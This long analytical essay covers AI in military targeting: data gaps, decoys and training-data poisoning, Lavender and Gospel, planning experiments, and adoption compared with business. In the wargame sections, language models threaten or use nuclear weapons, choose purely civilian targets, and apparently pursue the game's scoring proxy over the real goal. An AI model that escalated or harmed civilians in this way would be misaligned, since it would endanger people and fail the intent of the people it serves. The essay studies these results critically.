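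Landscape can matter as much as angle. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to find flooded buildings from overhead images of Houston. It might not work in Orenburg in Russia or Liers in Germany, where the surroundings look very different. Distribution shift also affects civilian models. Those that predicted shopping and traffic began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. But businesses usually discover such errors much sooner than a headquarters that has struck the wrong building behind enemy lines.

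### Labels that nobody can check

Training and testing both treat image labels as correct. This is reasonable for a clear photograph of a tank, which any expert can check, but less so for a label such as "command post" or "destroyed", which an analyst may have inferred from a roof and some parked vehicles.

Even in civilian life, people seldom check such labels on the ground. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (2025), a study of damage labels after disasters, found no earlier attempt to measure how well human labels of aerial imagery matched ground-level inspections. Two earlier projects had compared automated labels with inspections. In the larger one, researchers matched 830 of 909 inspection records to buildings by assigning each record to any building within 20 metres, so on a dense street one record could be matched to several houses. Inspectors could reach these places, but in a war the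 buildings that matter most are often in enemy territory.

A test can also miss labelling errors if its own labels contain them. Suppose analysts always mistake one kind of delivery yard for a military depot, and such yards make up 10% of both the training images and the test images. A model that copies the analysts perfectly will score 100% but be right only 90% of the time. A model that also recognised the yards correctly would score only 90%, so a buyer comparing the scores would choose the less accurate model.

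Combat produces new labels, but mostly for buildings that were struck. Staff study the damage at those buildings and learn much less about the ones they left alone, so they rarely discover which military sites the model missed. A strike may also destroy the evidence of what a building was. If a headquarters records each struck building as military without independent proof, and engineers retrain the model on those records, the model will repeat its original mistakes with more confidence.

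### Entries that go out of date

A database entry that was correct when an analyst wrote it can be wrong by the time a planner uses it, as appears to have happened at Minab. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which retells an investigation by the Los Angeles Times, contrasts the speed of AI with the ageing databases that hold American target records. The Defense Intelligence Agency oversees both the older database, MIDB, and its intended replacement, MARS.

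If every entry is right at first and 2% of the sites still in military use turn civilian each year, 18% of the entries are wrong after ten years. A commander who requires a probability of at least 0.8 that a site is still military could rely on the entry alone for about 11 years. If 5% of sites change each year, that period shrinks to a little over four years. Real rates of change vary by place and kind of building, and a war can speed them up, for example when a local authority turns a barracks into a shelter. The date of an entry is therefore part of the evidence, and software that merges entries onto a map without their dates discards it.

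Merging data can also make one old fact look like several. For example, an analyst writes a report based on a database, another analyst uses the report to label an image, and a language model then summarises the database, report and label as agreeing. The planner sees three sources that all rest on the same observation.

Some targeting experts hope that AI software will compare target records with public services such as Google Maps and flag mismatches for people to review, according to The Decoder. This is promising because a false alarm takes only some of an analyst's time, while a correct one may save many lives. It would work best for places with a public name, such as schools and clinics, and less well for a private house or a new shelter that appears on no map. Public maps also go out of date.

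### Decoys and poisoned data

Operational data can be skewed even when the enemy does nothing. Probasco and colleagues note that units with poor communications may not report their own position accurately, and that one platform can flood the data with readings from a single sensor until both people and software rely too heavily on that sensor. Enemies make this worse because some are better than others at deception and at avoiding collection. CSET concludes that such biases can significantly affect an AI system's output.

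Decoys show why deception is different from ordinary error. Suppose an enemy has 100 missile launchers and puts out 400 inflatable copies. If the copies are good, the classifier flags 95% of both, or 95 launchers and 380 decoys, so only 20% of the flags are correct. Launchers made up the same share of the objects before the classifier ran, because it is just as likely to flag a decoy as a launcher. More pictures of launchers won't help if the two look the same in a picture. The force needs a sensor that detects something the copies lack, such as engine heat, and the enemy can then try to imitate that too.

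Striking a decoy mostly wastes a weapon, unless the decoy is near people's homes. Camouflage can do more harm to civilians. If launchers are disguised as ordinary lorries, a force that wants to find them has to let its targeting system flag objects that look like lorries, and most of those will be ordinary lorries. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian weapon maker, told Air Force Times that autonomous targeting is effective in big offensives "where targets are not camouflaged".

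Poisoning corrupts the data used to train a model, rather than the data it receives in operation, as a decoy does. Someone with access to the training images might change their labels, but an enemy without access could also poison the data. For example, it could park its launchers beside red tarpaulins for months while drones are filming, so that the model learns to associate launchers with tarpaulins, and then remove the tarpaulins before an attack. An ordinary test would not reveal this, because the test images would contain tarpaulins too. Poisoning is hard to document, since a force that discovered it would have good reason to keep quiet. Nobody was trying to deceive the program in the 2021 test, where a change of sensor was enough to cause errors, although Defense One treated the test as a reminder of how vulnerable AI can be to spoofed data.

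### What Ukraine's footage supplies

Ukraine provides the strongest evidence that data is not always scarce in war. Its defence ministry runs a platform called Avengers AI Labs, where approved companies train and test models on images from the front. *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the platform holds more than 5 million annotated frames, along with sensor data on millions of detected objects, including tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. Most of this data comes from DELTA, the Ukrainian forces' battle management system.

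Access to data from the war in Ukraine is widening. In January 2026, *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026) described a secure environment called the Dataroom, where Ukrainian defence companies can train and validate their algorithms. Kyiv announced a data partnership with Germany in April and signed one with Britain in August, according to *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026). *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reports that the company Enabled Intelligence plans to train drone software on 500,000 hours of footage from the war.

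For common military equipment seen from a drone, this greatly reduces the shortage. New combat footage also keeps arriving, so engineers can retrain their models when Russian units adopt a new kind of camouflage. A model trained on last month's footage is much more likely to recognise the camouflaged equipment than one that relies on a pre-war archive.

The totals still overstate how much a model can learn from the data. Successive frames of one tank crossing a field are almost identical, so 5 million frames contain far fewer than 5 million distinct examples. Ukraine anonymises the data and delays its release to protect soldiers who are still fighting, and British companies cannot download the underlying images. These precautions are sensible, since an enemy who knew the training data could design decoys around it, but the delay means that outside developers work with older material.

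Ukraine's defence ministry says that systems trained on the data analyse over 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help to identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time. This is impressive evidence of use at scale, but we can't tell from the 70% figure how many things the systems flagged wrongly. The example of the district of 10,000 buildings shows how much that matters. False flags may be less of a problem at the front, where most vehicles in view are military and most civilians have left, than in a city far behind the lines, which is more like the district.

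Footage from Ukraine is less useful for other wars and other tasks. It contains little about warships in the Pacific, and a picture of a T-72 tank doesn't help anyone decide whether a former barracks is now a clinic. Developers are already building for conditions unlike those in which Ukraine collected the data. Antoniuk reports that the first technology from the British partnership will probably guard a defence site in Britain against "protestors and hostile actors", and that the government may later extend it to airports, prisons and railways. Any system trained on data from the front will need fresh testing at these sites, because the people there will mostly be civilians.

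### Synthetic images

Developers can make synthetic images where real ones are lacking. In *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026) tried this with 15 types of military vehicle. They taught an image generator what each vehicle looks like from only 8 or 24 photographs per type, then had it produce 150 new pictures of each. They made another 150 per type by placing detailed 3D models in realistic scenes. In a further version, the generator had to follow outlines taken from the 3D models, which let the researchers control the vehicle's angle and pose. They then trained a detector on different mixtures of these images and tested it on 449 real photographs.

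| Images used to train the detector | 8 photographs per type | 24 photographs per type |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
| Photographs and generated images | 70.9 | 85.9 |
| Photographs and 3D-model images | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| All three | 79.1 | 88.4 |
| All three, with generated images following outlines | 82.7 | 89.3 |

The scores are average precision, in per cent, averaged over the 15 types. Synthetic images clearly help when photographs are very scarce, but only as a supplement, since a detector trained on 3D-model images alone scored 26.6. The best mixture with 8 photographs of each vehicle did about as well as 24 photographs with no synthetic images, so 16 more photographs helped about as much as 300 synthetic images. Another 16 photographs may be easy to find for a common vehicle but impossible for a new missile launcher that the enemy has shown once. Synthetic images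 are most valuable in the second case.

Making artificial pictures of the launcher still requires knowing what it looks like. A 3D model built from one blurred photograph will contain guesses, which the detector will learn. The test also used mainly close-up views, in which vehicles are easy to find, and most of the improvement came from telling similar vehicles apart. Fokkinga and colleagues say that more militarily relevant scenes would probably have smaller or more distant objects, for which flaws in the artificial pictures may matter more.

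Synthetic images can also inherit the limits of the real images used to generate them. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Satellite-Based Analysis of Battle-Damaged Agricultural Fields in Ukraine* (2026) describes a system for recognising fields with bomb craters. All its real images came from one broad region and one satellite source, so it is uncertain how well the results would apply to other soils, seasons and sensors. According to the study, the generator may also reproduce its training images or exaggerate quirks in how they were taken.

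Simulation works least well where real data is scarcest. Probasco and colleagues observe that it works for missiles, tanks and ships because engineers understand the physics and can test the results. It may not work for political or social questions, where cause and effect are not fully understood. A simulator can show how a launcher looks at dusk, but it can't supply the missing battle data for a model that predicts when a brigade will withdraw unless the simulator's designers already know how commanders decide.

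### General-purpose models

Another way to ease the shortage is to use models trained on huge numbers of ordinary pictures, which may need few or no military examples. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP and its successors, which learn from pictures paired with text and can then match a new photograph to the best name on a list. With no military training, the original CLIP models reached at most 34.8% accuracy on 18 kinds of military vehicle, and the best newer model reached 88.5%, compared with about 6% for guessing.

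This is a large improvement, and it weakens the claim that armed forces must collect thousands of labelled examples of everything. But the photographs came from public sources, so the models may have seen some of them before. Every picture also showed a military vehicle, so the test measured how well the models tell a T-72 from a T-90, but not how often they would mistake a combine harvester for a tank.

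In tests that covered parts of each picture with artificial rain, snow or solid bars, scattered specks and streaks reduced accuracy more than large blocks did. For one of the stronger models, covering about 80% of the picture with bars cut accuracy by 21.6 percentage points, while the same amount of rain cut it by 60.2 points. Heavy rain breaks up every part of a vehicle, while a wall that hides half of it still leaves the turret whole.

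Extra training on a handful of military images had mixed results. With 16 images per type, one model's accuracy on clear images rose from 55.6% to 88.0%, but it then lost a larger share of its accuracy in snow. Its average accuracy over all amounts of snow, calculated by multiplying the study's measure of robustness by the accuracy on clear images, was about 30% before the extra training and 32% after. A force that tested the model only on clear images would therefore greatly overestimate how much the training had improved it in snow.

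Satellite and radar images are harder for general-purpose models than photographs of vehicles, probably because the internet contains fewer of them. *RRS-10K* (Lai, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 10,738 satellite images of military scenes in 24 countries, and describes performance without special training as "only moderate". The models were weak at locating the object a question referred to and at complex reasoning about a scene, and often confused airports, training grounds and launching sites. On radar images, *FUSAR-KLIP* (2025) found that commercial models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 did worse than models built for such images.

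Companies have released stronger general-purpose models since these tests, so the gap may already be smaller. Such progress reduces the need for military training data more than the need for operational data. A model that recognises every type of building still needs a recent picture of the one being assessed, and even then, a barracks recently converted into a clinic may look the same from above.

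## Objectives that cannot be fixed in advance

The strike calculation assumed that commanders already know V and L, the values they place on hitting a military object and on avoiding a civilian one. In practice, commanders rarely have such numbers, and better data or more careful thought would not always produce them.

### Why military goals resist specification

A parcel company can tell its routing software to minimise delivery time, because a minute counts the same on every street and the company can put a price on a late parcel. A website that wants clicks can count them. Commercial goals are imperfect too, since a site can win clicks with misleading headlines and then lose subscribers. But the company's accounts show both the gain and the loss in money, usually soon enough for managers to change the goal.

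Military goals change during a war, often for political reasons. On Monday a bridge may be worth destroying because enemy reinforcements need it. By Friday the government has ordered an advance, and the commander's own supply lorries need the bridge. A classifier would label the bridge correctly on both days, but the value of destroying it has gone from positive to negative.

Orders are also vague on purpose. A commander's intent is a short statement of what an operation is for, such as stopping the enemy at the river while keeping the town running. It lets subordinates depart from the plan when it stops making sense. A planner could turn the intent into a formula that weighs days of delay against hours without electricity, but would have to invent the weights, and the commander might reject them after seeing the first plan based on them.

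Military advantage has no agreed unit. Staff could count launchers destroyed, rockets prevented or days gained, and each count might rank the same strikes differently. It is also unclear how much of the war to include. According to *Reflections on “Incidental Harm”* (2018), a law journal article, there is agreement that the relevant scope is neither a single strike nor a whole campaign, but the range between the two is wide. For example, bombing a bridge far from a planned landing may achieve nothing in itself but still save the landing by drawing defenders away.

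Proportionality requires the commander to weigh this advantage against civilian deaths and injuries. In *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) tested whether experts agree on how to weigh them. They gave two wartime scenarios to 289 academics who study the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 US citizens, and asked how much harm to civilians would be legitimate. The academics and officers understood the principle in the abstract and, unlike the lay people, responded well to the facts that ought to matter. But neither group came reasonably close to agreement.

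Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, said in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* that "nobody can actually say what this number should be", referring to the coefficient that would convert military value into a permitted number of civilian deaths. Officers might agree more with a full target file and a lawyer present than they did on two short scenarios. Still, a developer who wanted to program the coefficient would have no settled expert opinion to copy.

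### When a count replaces the goal

When people cannot measure what they want, they often measure something else. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) describes the best-known military example, the body count in Vietnam. Robert McNamara, US defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, brought management methods from the Ford car company to the Pentagon. Captured territory meant little in Vietnam, so the number of enemy dead became the measure of progress. Units exaggerated the count to please their superiors and played down their own losses. Gallitelli cites a later finding by General Douglas Kinnard that only 2% of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure.

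Drone footage and automatic counting might have stopped units from inflating the body count in the Vietnam War. But even an accurate count would have been a poor measure of whether the Viet Cong were willing to go on fighting.

Numbers do have uses in war. Gallitelli also describes Christopher Lawrence's work, which used a database of 752 battles from 1904 to 1991 to show that measures such as force ratios help explain who wins. Nobody gains by faking a force ratio used as an input to a prediction, but a unit gains a good deal by faking a figure on which its superiors judge it.

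Target counts are today's closest equivalent. Suppose a system finds 100 buildings with a 95% chance of being military and another 200 with a 60% chance. If striking a military building gains V = 1 and striking any other building loses L = 4, each strike in the first group is worth 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75, and each in the second is worth 0.60 − 1.60 = −1. A headquarters that strikes all 300 buildings can report three times as many targets as one that strikes only the first group, but it scores −125 instead of +75.

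The White House count of over 13,000 targets in the Iran war has the same weakness. Common Dreams reported that an intelligence source in Israel told +972 Magazine the army used to create 50 targets a year in Gaza and could now produce 100 in a day. "It really is like a factory," the source said. *Everything is intentional*, a BDS Movement campaign page, quotes another officer who told +972 that the emphasis was "on quantity and not on quality". Both sources are anonymous, but their remarks describe what one would expect when a headquarters values output it can count.

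### Lavender and Gospel

The source who described the factory was talking about Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew. +972's sources describe it as a platform that generates targets almost automatically, but the Washington Post's sources describe an umbrella system that collected estimates from several algorithms and that analysts could search.

One of those algorithms, Lavender, assessed people. In *'Lavender'*, an investigation for +972, Abraham (2024) reported that the Israeli army had used the algorithm to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination. The account relies on six Israeli intelligence officers, whom +972 Magazine (2024) identified only by an initial. Fortune (2024) could not verify the account.

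Lavender scored each person on how likely they were to belong to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, according to three people cited by the Washington Post, as relayed by The Jerusalem Post. Sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, being mentioned in Hamas files, or frequently changing address or phone could raise the score. Changes of address or phone are a poor signal in a war, because people who flee bombing move often and may lose or swap their phones. "Belong" is also ambiguous. Hamas governed Gaza as well as fighting from it, so its files could name clerks as well as fighters, and the law treats the two very differently.

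Someone has to choose a cut-off to turn scores into a list. It is unclear who chose Lavender's, or how. Moving the cut-off can add or remove thousands of names without any new intelligence about any of them. The system marked 37,000 Palestinians in the first weeks of the war, according to Common Dreams' summary of the investigation.

According to the passage of the investigation reproduced by Longreads (2024), the army then gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, and did not require them to check why the machine had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One officer said staff typically spent about "20 seconds" on each target, confirming that the target was a man. In *Israel’s lethal AI*, Nover gives the reported error rate as 10%. Many errors involved phones. If a suspect had passed his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, the army might bomb that person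 at home with his family, and an officer called B. said this "happened often".

The sources also said that the army had set limits on civilian deaths in advance. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025), a legal policy note, quotes one as saying that anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two could be bombed without special permission, even if the strike would kill 20 civilians. Another source said that the number permitted for a senior official had risen from dozens in earlier operations to hundreds.

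The Israeli military (IDF) rejects much of this. On its website, it calls it "completely false" that the two tools select targets autonomously or that it uses them to strike in breach of international law. In a press statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, it denied using AI to identify members of armed groups or to estimate who might be one. It said Lavender was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to verify independently that each target met the legal definitions. It also rejected "outright" the claim that it had a policy to kill tens of thousands of people (*Expedient or Reckless?*, Opinio Juris, 2024).

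Some of this disagreement may be about wording. A spokesman said the database was "not a list of operatives eligible for attack", but UPI (2024) called the distinction unclear, since Israel claims the right to attack any member of Hamas. The claim about independent checks and the officers' account could both be true, because a directive may require a check that staff then perform in 20 seconds. The denial that any system predicts who is a terrorist is harder to reconcile with a score for likely membership. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools used in Gaza, not all of them AI, relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Without access to the system or its records, outsiders cannot establish the error rate or how long reviews usually took.

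### One judgement applied to thousands of cases

If the officers' account is broadly right, human judgement still governed how the machine was used. People decided what counted as membership, where to set the cut-off, how much checking to require and how many civilian deaths to accept. They made these choices once, before anyone knew who would be in which house. This fits Lindsay's suggestion that permissive rules did more harm than automation bias, although the two probably reinforced each other.

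Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that one act of judgement can cover thousands of cases if people can say in advance what to do in each. People could not do that here, because two men with the same score and rank may differ in whether they are still fighting, whether children are asleep in the next room, and whether the army could wait until they leave home. The law requires someone to weigh those facts for each attack.

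By setting a limit of 20, the army also sets the coefficient that the experts could not agree on, and so decides what a junior fighter's death is worth without anyone having to defend the figure. Suppose it carries out ten strikes on low-ranking suspects, each at the limit, and Lavender has mistakenly marked one civilian as a suspect. The strikes kill nine fighters and 201 civilians. Actual strikes may have killed far fewer civilians, but the limit permits this result.

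The United States has used similar numbers. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) cites a threshold of 30 expected civilian deaths in Iraq in 2003 and 35 for urban strikes in Afghanistan in 2008. Strikes above the threshold needed approval from as high as the defence secretary. As written, this resembles the reported Israeli rule, under which strikes below the threshold needed no special permission. The effect of such a rule depends on whether anyone still weighs the strikes that fall below the threshold. If someone does, the rule only determines who makes that judgement. Otherwise, it lets staff accept up to that many civilian deaths for each target without considering whether the strike is justified.

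Dorsey argues that such casualty cut-offs turn a judgement about context into arithmetic, and that AI extends the habit by producing casualty estimates quickly and on a large scale. The danger is real, but it lies in how the estimates are used. A commander should want the most accurate prediction possible of how many people will probably die, but deciding whether that number is excessive still takes judgement. A fixed limit can help if it makes leaders argue openly about how many deaths they will accept, as Holewinski hoped, but it does harm when staff treat every strike below it as lawful.

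The need for speed does not fully explain the 20-second reviews either. At that pace, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At 20 minutes each, reviewing them would take about 12,300 hours, which 50 people working eight hours a day could finish in a month. Proper validation might take much longer than 20 minutes, and fresh intelligence would keep adding names. But a large army could have scrutinized each name far more than the officers described, so the lack of scrutiny was at least partly a choice.

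How many civilian casualties a military accepts depends on the war. In a survey, De Wijze and colleagues found that Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American officers, years before sources described the limits in Gaza. The officers' answers were not orders, and different officers may have set those limits. Still, a targeting system built on the survey answers would have poorly matched the policy reported in 2023.

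### Planning with clear criteria

Machines can plan well when people have settled what a plan must achieve. The US Air Force tests this in its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments. Major General Robert Claude told Breaking Defense (2025) and other reporters that algorithms in the second experiment produced attack plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but that not all the plans would have worked. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts Claude's caution with the Air Force's enthusiastic press release.

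The third experiment had better results. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account by Henley, describes six company teams and one Air Force team working with American, Canadian and British operators in a simulated coalition battle. They had to produce courses of action, sequences of steps that carry out the commander's intent. For example, a bomber can approach a target by several routes, each with different risks and different needs for refuelling, reconnaissance and jamming.

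People took about 19 minutes to produce their options, 48% of which were "viable and tactically valid". The software took less than a minute and was up to 90% faster overall, and 97% of the best tool's options met the same standard. Breaking Defense (2026) likewise reports that "at least one" of the algorithms beat the people on speed, quantity and errors, which does not mean that all of them did.

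Henley doesn't define "valid", give the number of plans or say who judged them. The software took account of risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces and the route, so a valid plan probably made tactical sense and was one the aircraft could carry out. The simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers announced airfield closures and delays themselves. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave people a starting point.

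Even with these gaps, the result is strong evidence that software can beat people at combining many known constraints under time pressure. Someone still has to check the plans, because if each has an independent 97% chance of being valid, a batch of ten will contain at least one bad plan about 26% of the time.

The experiment also began after the hardest choices about purpose had been made. An examiner can check whether a bomber has enough fuel to reach a bridge, but not whether destroying the bridge is worth the lives of the people crossing it. The published criteria do not include that second question.

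### Language models in crisis games

Crisis wargames specify less of the objective in advance. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes 21 games and 329 turns in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

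Both sides made nuclear threats or similar signals in 95% of games. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately, once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the game sometimes replaced a player's action with a more extreme one to simulate accidents. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing.

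GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference. A time limit also changes what winning means. In a game that ends on turn 20, a defeat on that turn is final and a nuclear strike has no aftermath, whereas a real government faces the consequences of both. The models may have sensibly pursued success as the game defined it, which would make the result another case of a measurable proxy replacing the goal.

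Drinkall ran 90 simulated conflicts, set in three regions, to see which targets GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 would choose. All three selected some purely civilian targets. LLaMA averaged 3.47 strikes on such targets per simulation and Gemini 0.90. Average expected civilian deaths in strikes on civilian and dual-use targets rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. Even a buyer who saw the choice between these models as a software purchase would therefore have been choosing how much civilian harm to risk.

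The largest of these tests, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), covered eight models and 151 scenarios. The researchers varied the wording and the country the model was advising, and asked every question five times with the options in random order, which produced about 380,000 answers. In a crisis, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening conventional or nuclear force, or using either.

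The models recommended nuclear use in under 2% of crisis answers. The share recommending either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. A model's five answers to the same question all agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions, and on 24% they included both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. A headquarters that asked a model only once would not know whether the answer was typical.

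*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) argues that such findings have caused too much alarm. Elbaum and Panter used an earlier wargame to test Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and asked it to write down its thoughts about de-escalation before acting. This reduced the average escalation score by 57% and nuclear actions to zero. Without that instruction, removing almost all randomness from the model's answers cut the score by 48%.

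The researchers tested only one model, but the result makes it hard to argue that language models are bound to escalate. The preference for less escalation came from the researchers, who told the model to think about escalation. Their score did not measure whether a country achieved its aims, as they acknowledge, so a state that gave in to every demand could have scored very well. A government trying to deter an invasion would have to decide how much escalation to risk, and the right prompt would depend on that decision.

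### What would count as getting a contested value right

Language models can infer unstated goals. In a small follow-up test by Jensen and colleagues, a quarter of the answers written for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first, although the question had only named the country. Models can also do well on tests of military rules. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models with 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics, and the best scored 95.4%. The claim that AI cannot deal with values at all is therefore out of date.

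But such a score does not measure the judgement needed to apply a rule, as one of the sample questions shows. It concerns the main constraint on a strike that has a significant military advantage but will probably kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the unit takes feasible precautions. The question can be answered without judging whether 15 deaths are excessive. De Wijze and colleagues found that people understood the principle but disagreed about how to apply it.

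Grading the harder question requires an answer key. Expert opinion can't provide one if half the officers would accept at most 5 deaths and the other half up to 30. A model that answered 17 would be close to the average but would satisfy almost nobody. An examiner could instead check whether a model predicts what a particular commander would decide. Such predictions would be useful for drafting plans, but the test would measure how well the model imitates the commander, who may be wrong.

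Some tests of an adviser don't require knowing the right answer. A sound adviser should give the same answer to the same case, respond to facts that matter and ignore those that don't. Models still have trouble with this. Their answers can differ between runs. The language of a prompt should not affect whether a model recommends a nuclear strike, but Jensen and colleagues cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) for the finding that some models recommend one far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

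Newer models may do better, and nobody gave Jensen's questions to human experts, who might also contradict themselves. But consistency is not enough. Gemini was the most consistent model in crises and also recommended nuclear use most often. Turning down a model's randomness makes it repeat its answer but does not improve the answer. A consistent mistake can also do more harm than an erratic one if a headquarters applies it to thousands of targets.

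Because experts disagree on the right number, philosophers and lawyers have looked for a different standard. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up to the experiment, proposes virtue ethics, which asks how a person of good character would act. Amichai Cohen, a legal scholar at the Israel Democracy Institute, would focus on how a force examines an attack beforehand and investigates the harm afterwards.

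Cohen's approach is easier to apply to software. An examiner could check whether a model mentioned the family next door, suggested a smaller weapon or a different time, and pointed out where the commander's instructions conflicted. Officers who disagree about how many deaths are excessive could still agree on whether the model had done those things.

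## Has adoption been harder in armed forces than in business?

If AI needs good data and settled goals, and war often lacks both, armed forces should find it harder to adopt than businesses have. "Harder" could mean that they take longer to field AI, hand fewer tasks over to it, need more staff to work with it, or suffer more from its mistakes. In the American record, which is the most public, the answer is different for each of these.

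### The business record

Businesses have also had some difficulty adopting AI. McKinsey's *The State of AI in 2025*, a survey of almost 2,000 people in 105 countries, found that 88% worked for organisations that regularly used AI in at least one part of the business. Only about a third of the organisations had begun to scale it up, and only 39% of respondents reported any effect on operating profit.

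McKinsey sells advice on AI, so it is useful to check its survey against *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which covers almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Models have improved since both surveys, so the effects are probably larger now.

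Even OpenAI, which makes AI models and has expert staff and detailed records of its own work, gets very different results from one task to the next. It reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, double the share in March. But the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. An armed force that reports wide use and uneven results is in much the same position as many companies.

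### How quickly Maven spread

Maven's team got algorithms to Somalia by the end of 2017, the year the project began, but special operations troops found the software useless and disconnected it, according to Lawfare. They later found that it sometimes helped, as in one raid when an algorithm detected somebody hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed. More than half of its detections were still wrong, but Maven reached over 60 sites in 2018.

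Every American regional command was using the Maven Smart System by March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*, 2026). James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said the system had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026).

The official figures for Maven's users are hard to reconcile. Mazol's figure in January was 50,000. In May, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress that Maven had "over 50 thousand users" and that users had increased fourfold (*Written Statement for the Record*, 2026). CSIS had estimated roughly 80,000 by extending Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. Nobody says how often a person must log in to count as a user. Still, doubling a user base in eight months would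 be good growth for most software companies, so "slower to field" is wrong about Maven.

It may be right about other projects. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) describes an Army contract with Microsoft, worth up to $22 billion, for headsets combining AI with augmented reality. The contract produced no effective prototype, and the Army reassigned it to another company, Anduril. Toh and Ayoub also report that autonomous drones from American start-ups were error-prone, hard to repair and easy to jam in Ukraine. Maven is an unusually successful project, so it alone is a poor guide to military adoption.

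Maven also spread quickly because it skipped some of the usual steps. On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make it a "program of record" by the end of September, which gives it its own line in the defence budget and a place in five-year spending plans. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown's CSET told DefenseScoop, in *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), that the designation is meant to get the services to organise training and maintenance. She said Maven had no formalised training because it lacked that status, and that it would probably have grown more slowly as a program of record. Tens of thousands of people were therefore using Maven during a war before the services had set up formal training.

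### Where the figure of 13,500 strikes comes from

*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an article by Brian Hudson for Foreign Policy In Focus, makes the boldest claim about Maven's use, that it supported almost all of some 13,500 American strikes in Iran. The article links to a Reuters story of 20 March, which is too early to be the source of the total because the armed forces did not announce even 13,000 strikes until 8 April.

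On that day General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets, including 4,000 dynamic targets engaged in real time (Shafaq News, *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran*, 2026). Caine was counting targets, and one target can take several strikes. Stanley testified that Maven and a second data platform "enabled" forces to strike more than 13,000 targets, which doesn't give a share either.

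"Almost all" could still be true. If staff keep the target list in Maven, nearly every strike passes through it, whether or not AI found the target. Assessing AI's contribution would require knowing how many targets a model detected first, how many came from folders that analysts had compiled before the war, and how often people rejected a suggestion. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

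The other official figures mostly measure activity. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that peak daily use of the language models rose by 4,425% and at one point reached about 20 billion tokens, the fragments of text that the models process. When asked what this use had produced, the Pentagon gave no specific examples from Iran.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

*Building the Tech Coalition*, a CSET study (Probasco, 2024), reports that about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched a targeting cell that had employed more than 2,000 in Iraq. This result is evidence against the claim that AI needs more staff. CSIS and Pfaff both repeat it, but the CSET study is its only source.

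Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. They studied how the corps had built the software and deliberately left out details of the system itself. They don't define the "performance" that the small cell matched or give an error rate for either cell. The exercises ranged from simulations to live fire against practice targets, whereas the cell in Iraq worked in a real war against people who were trying to hide.

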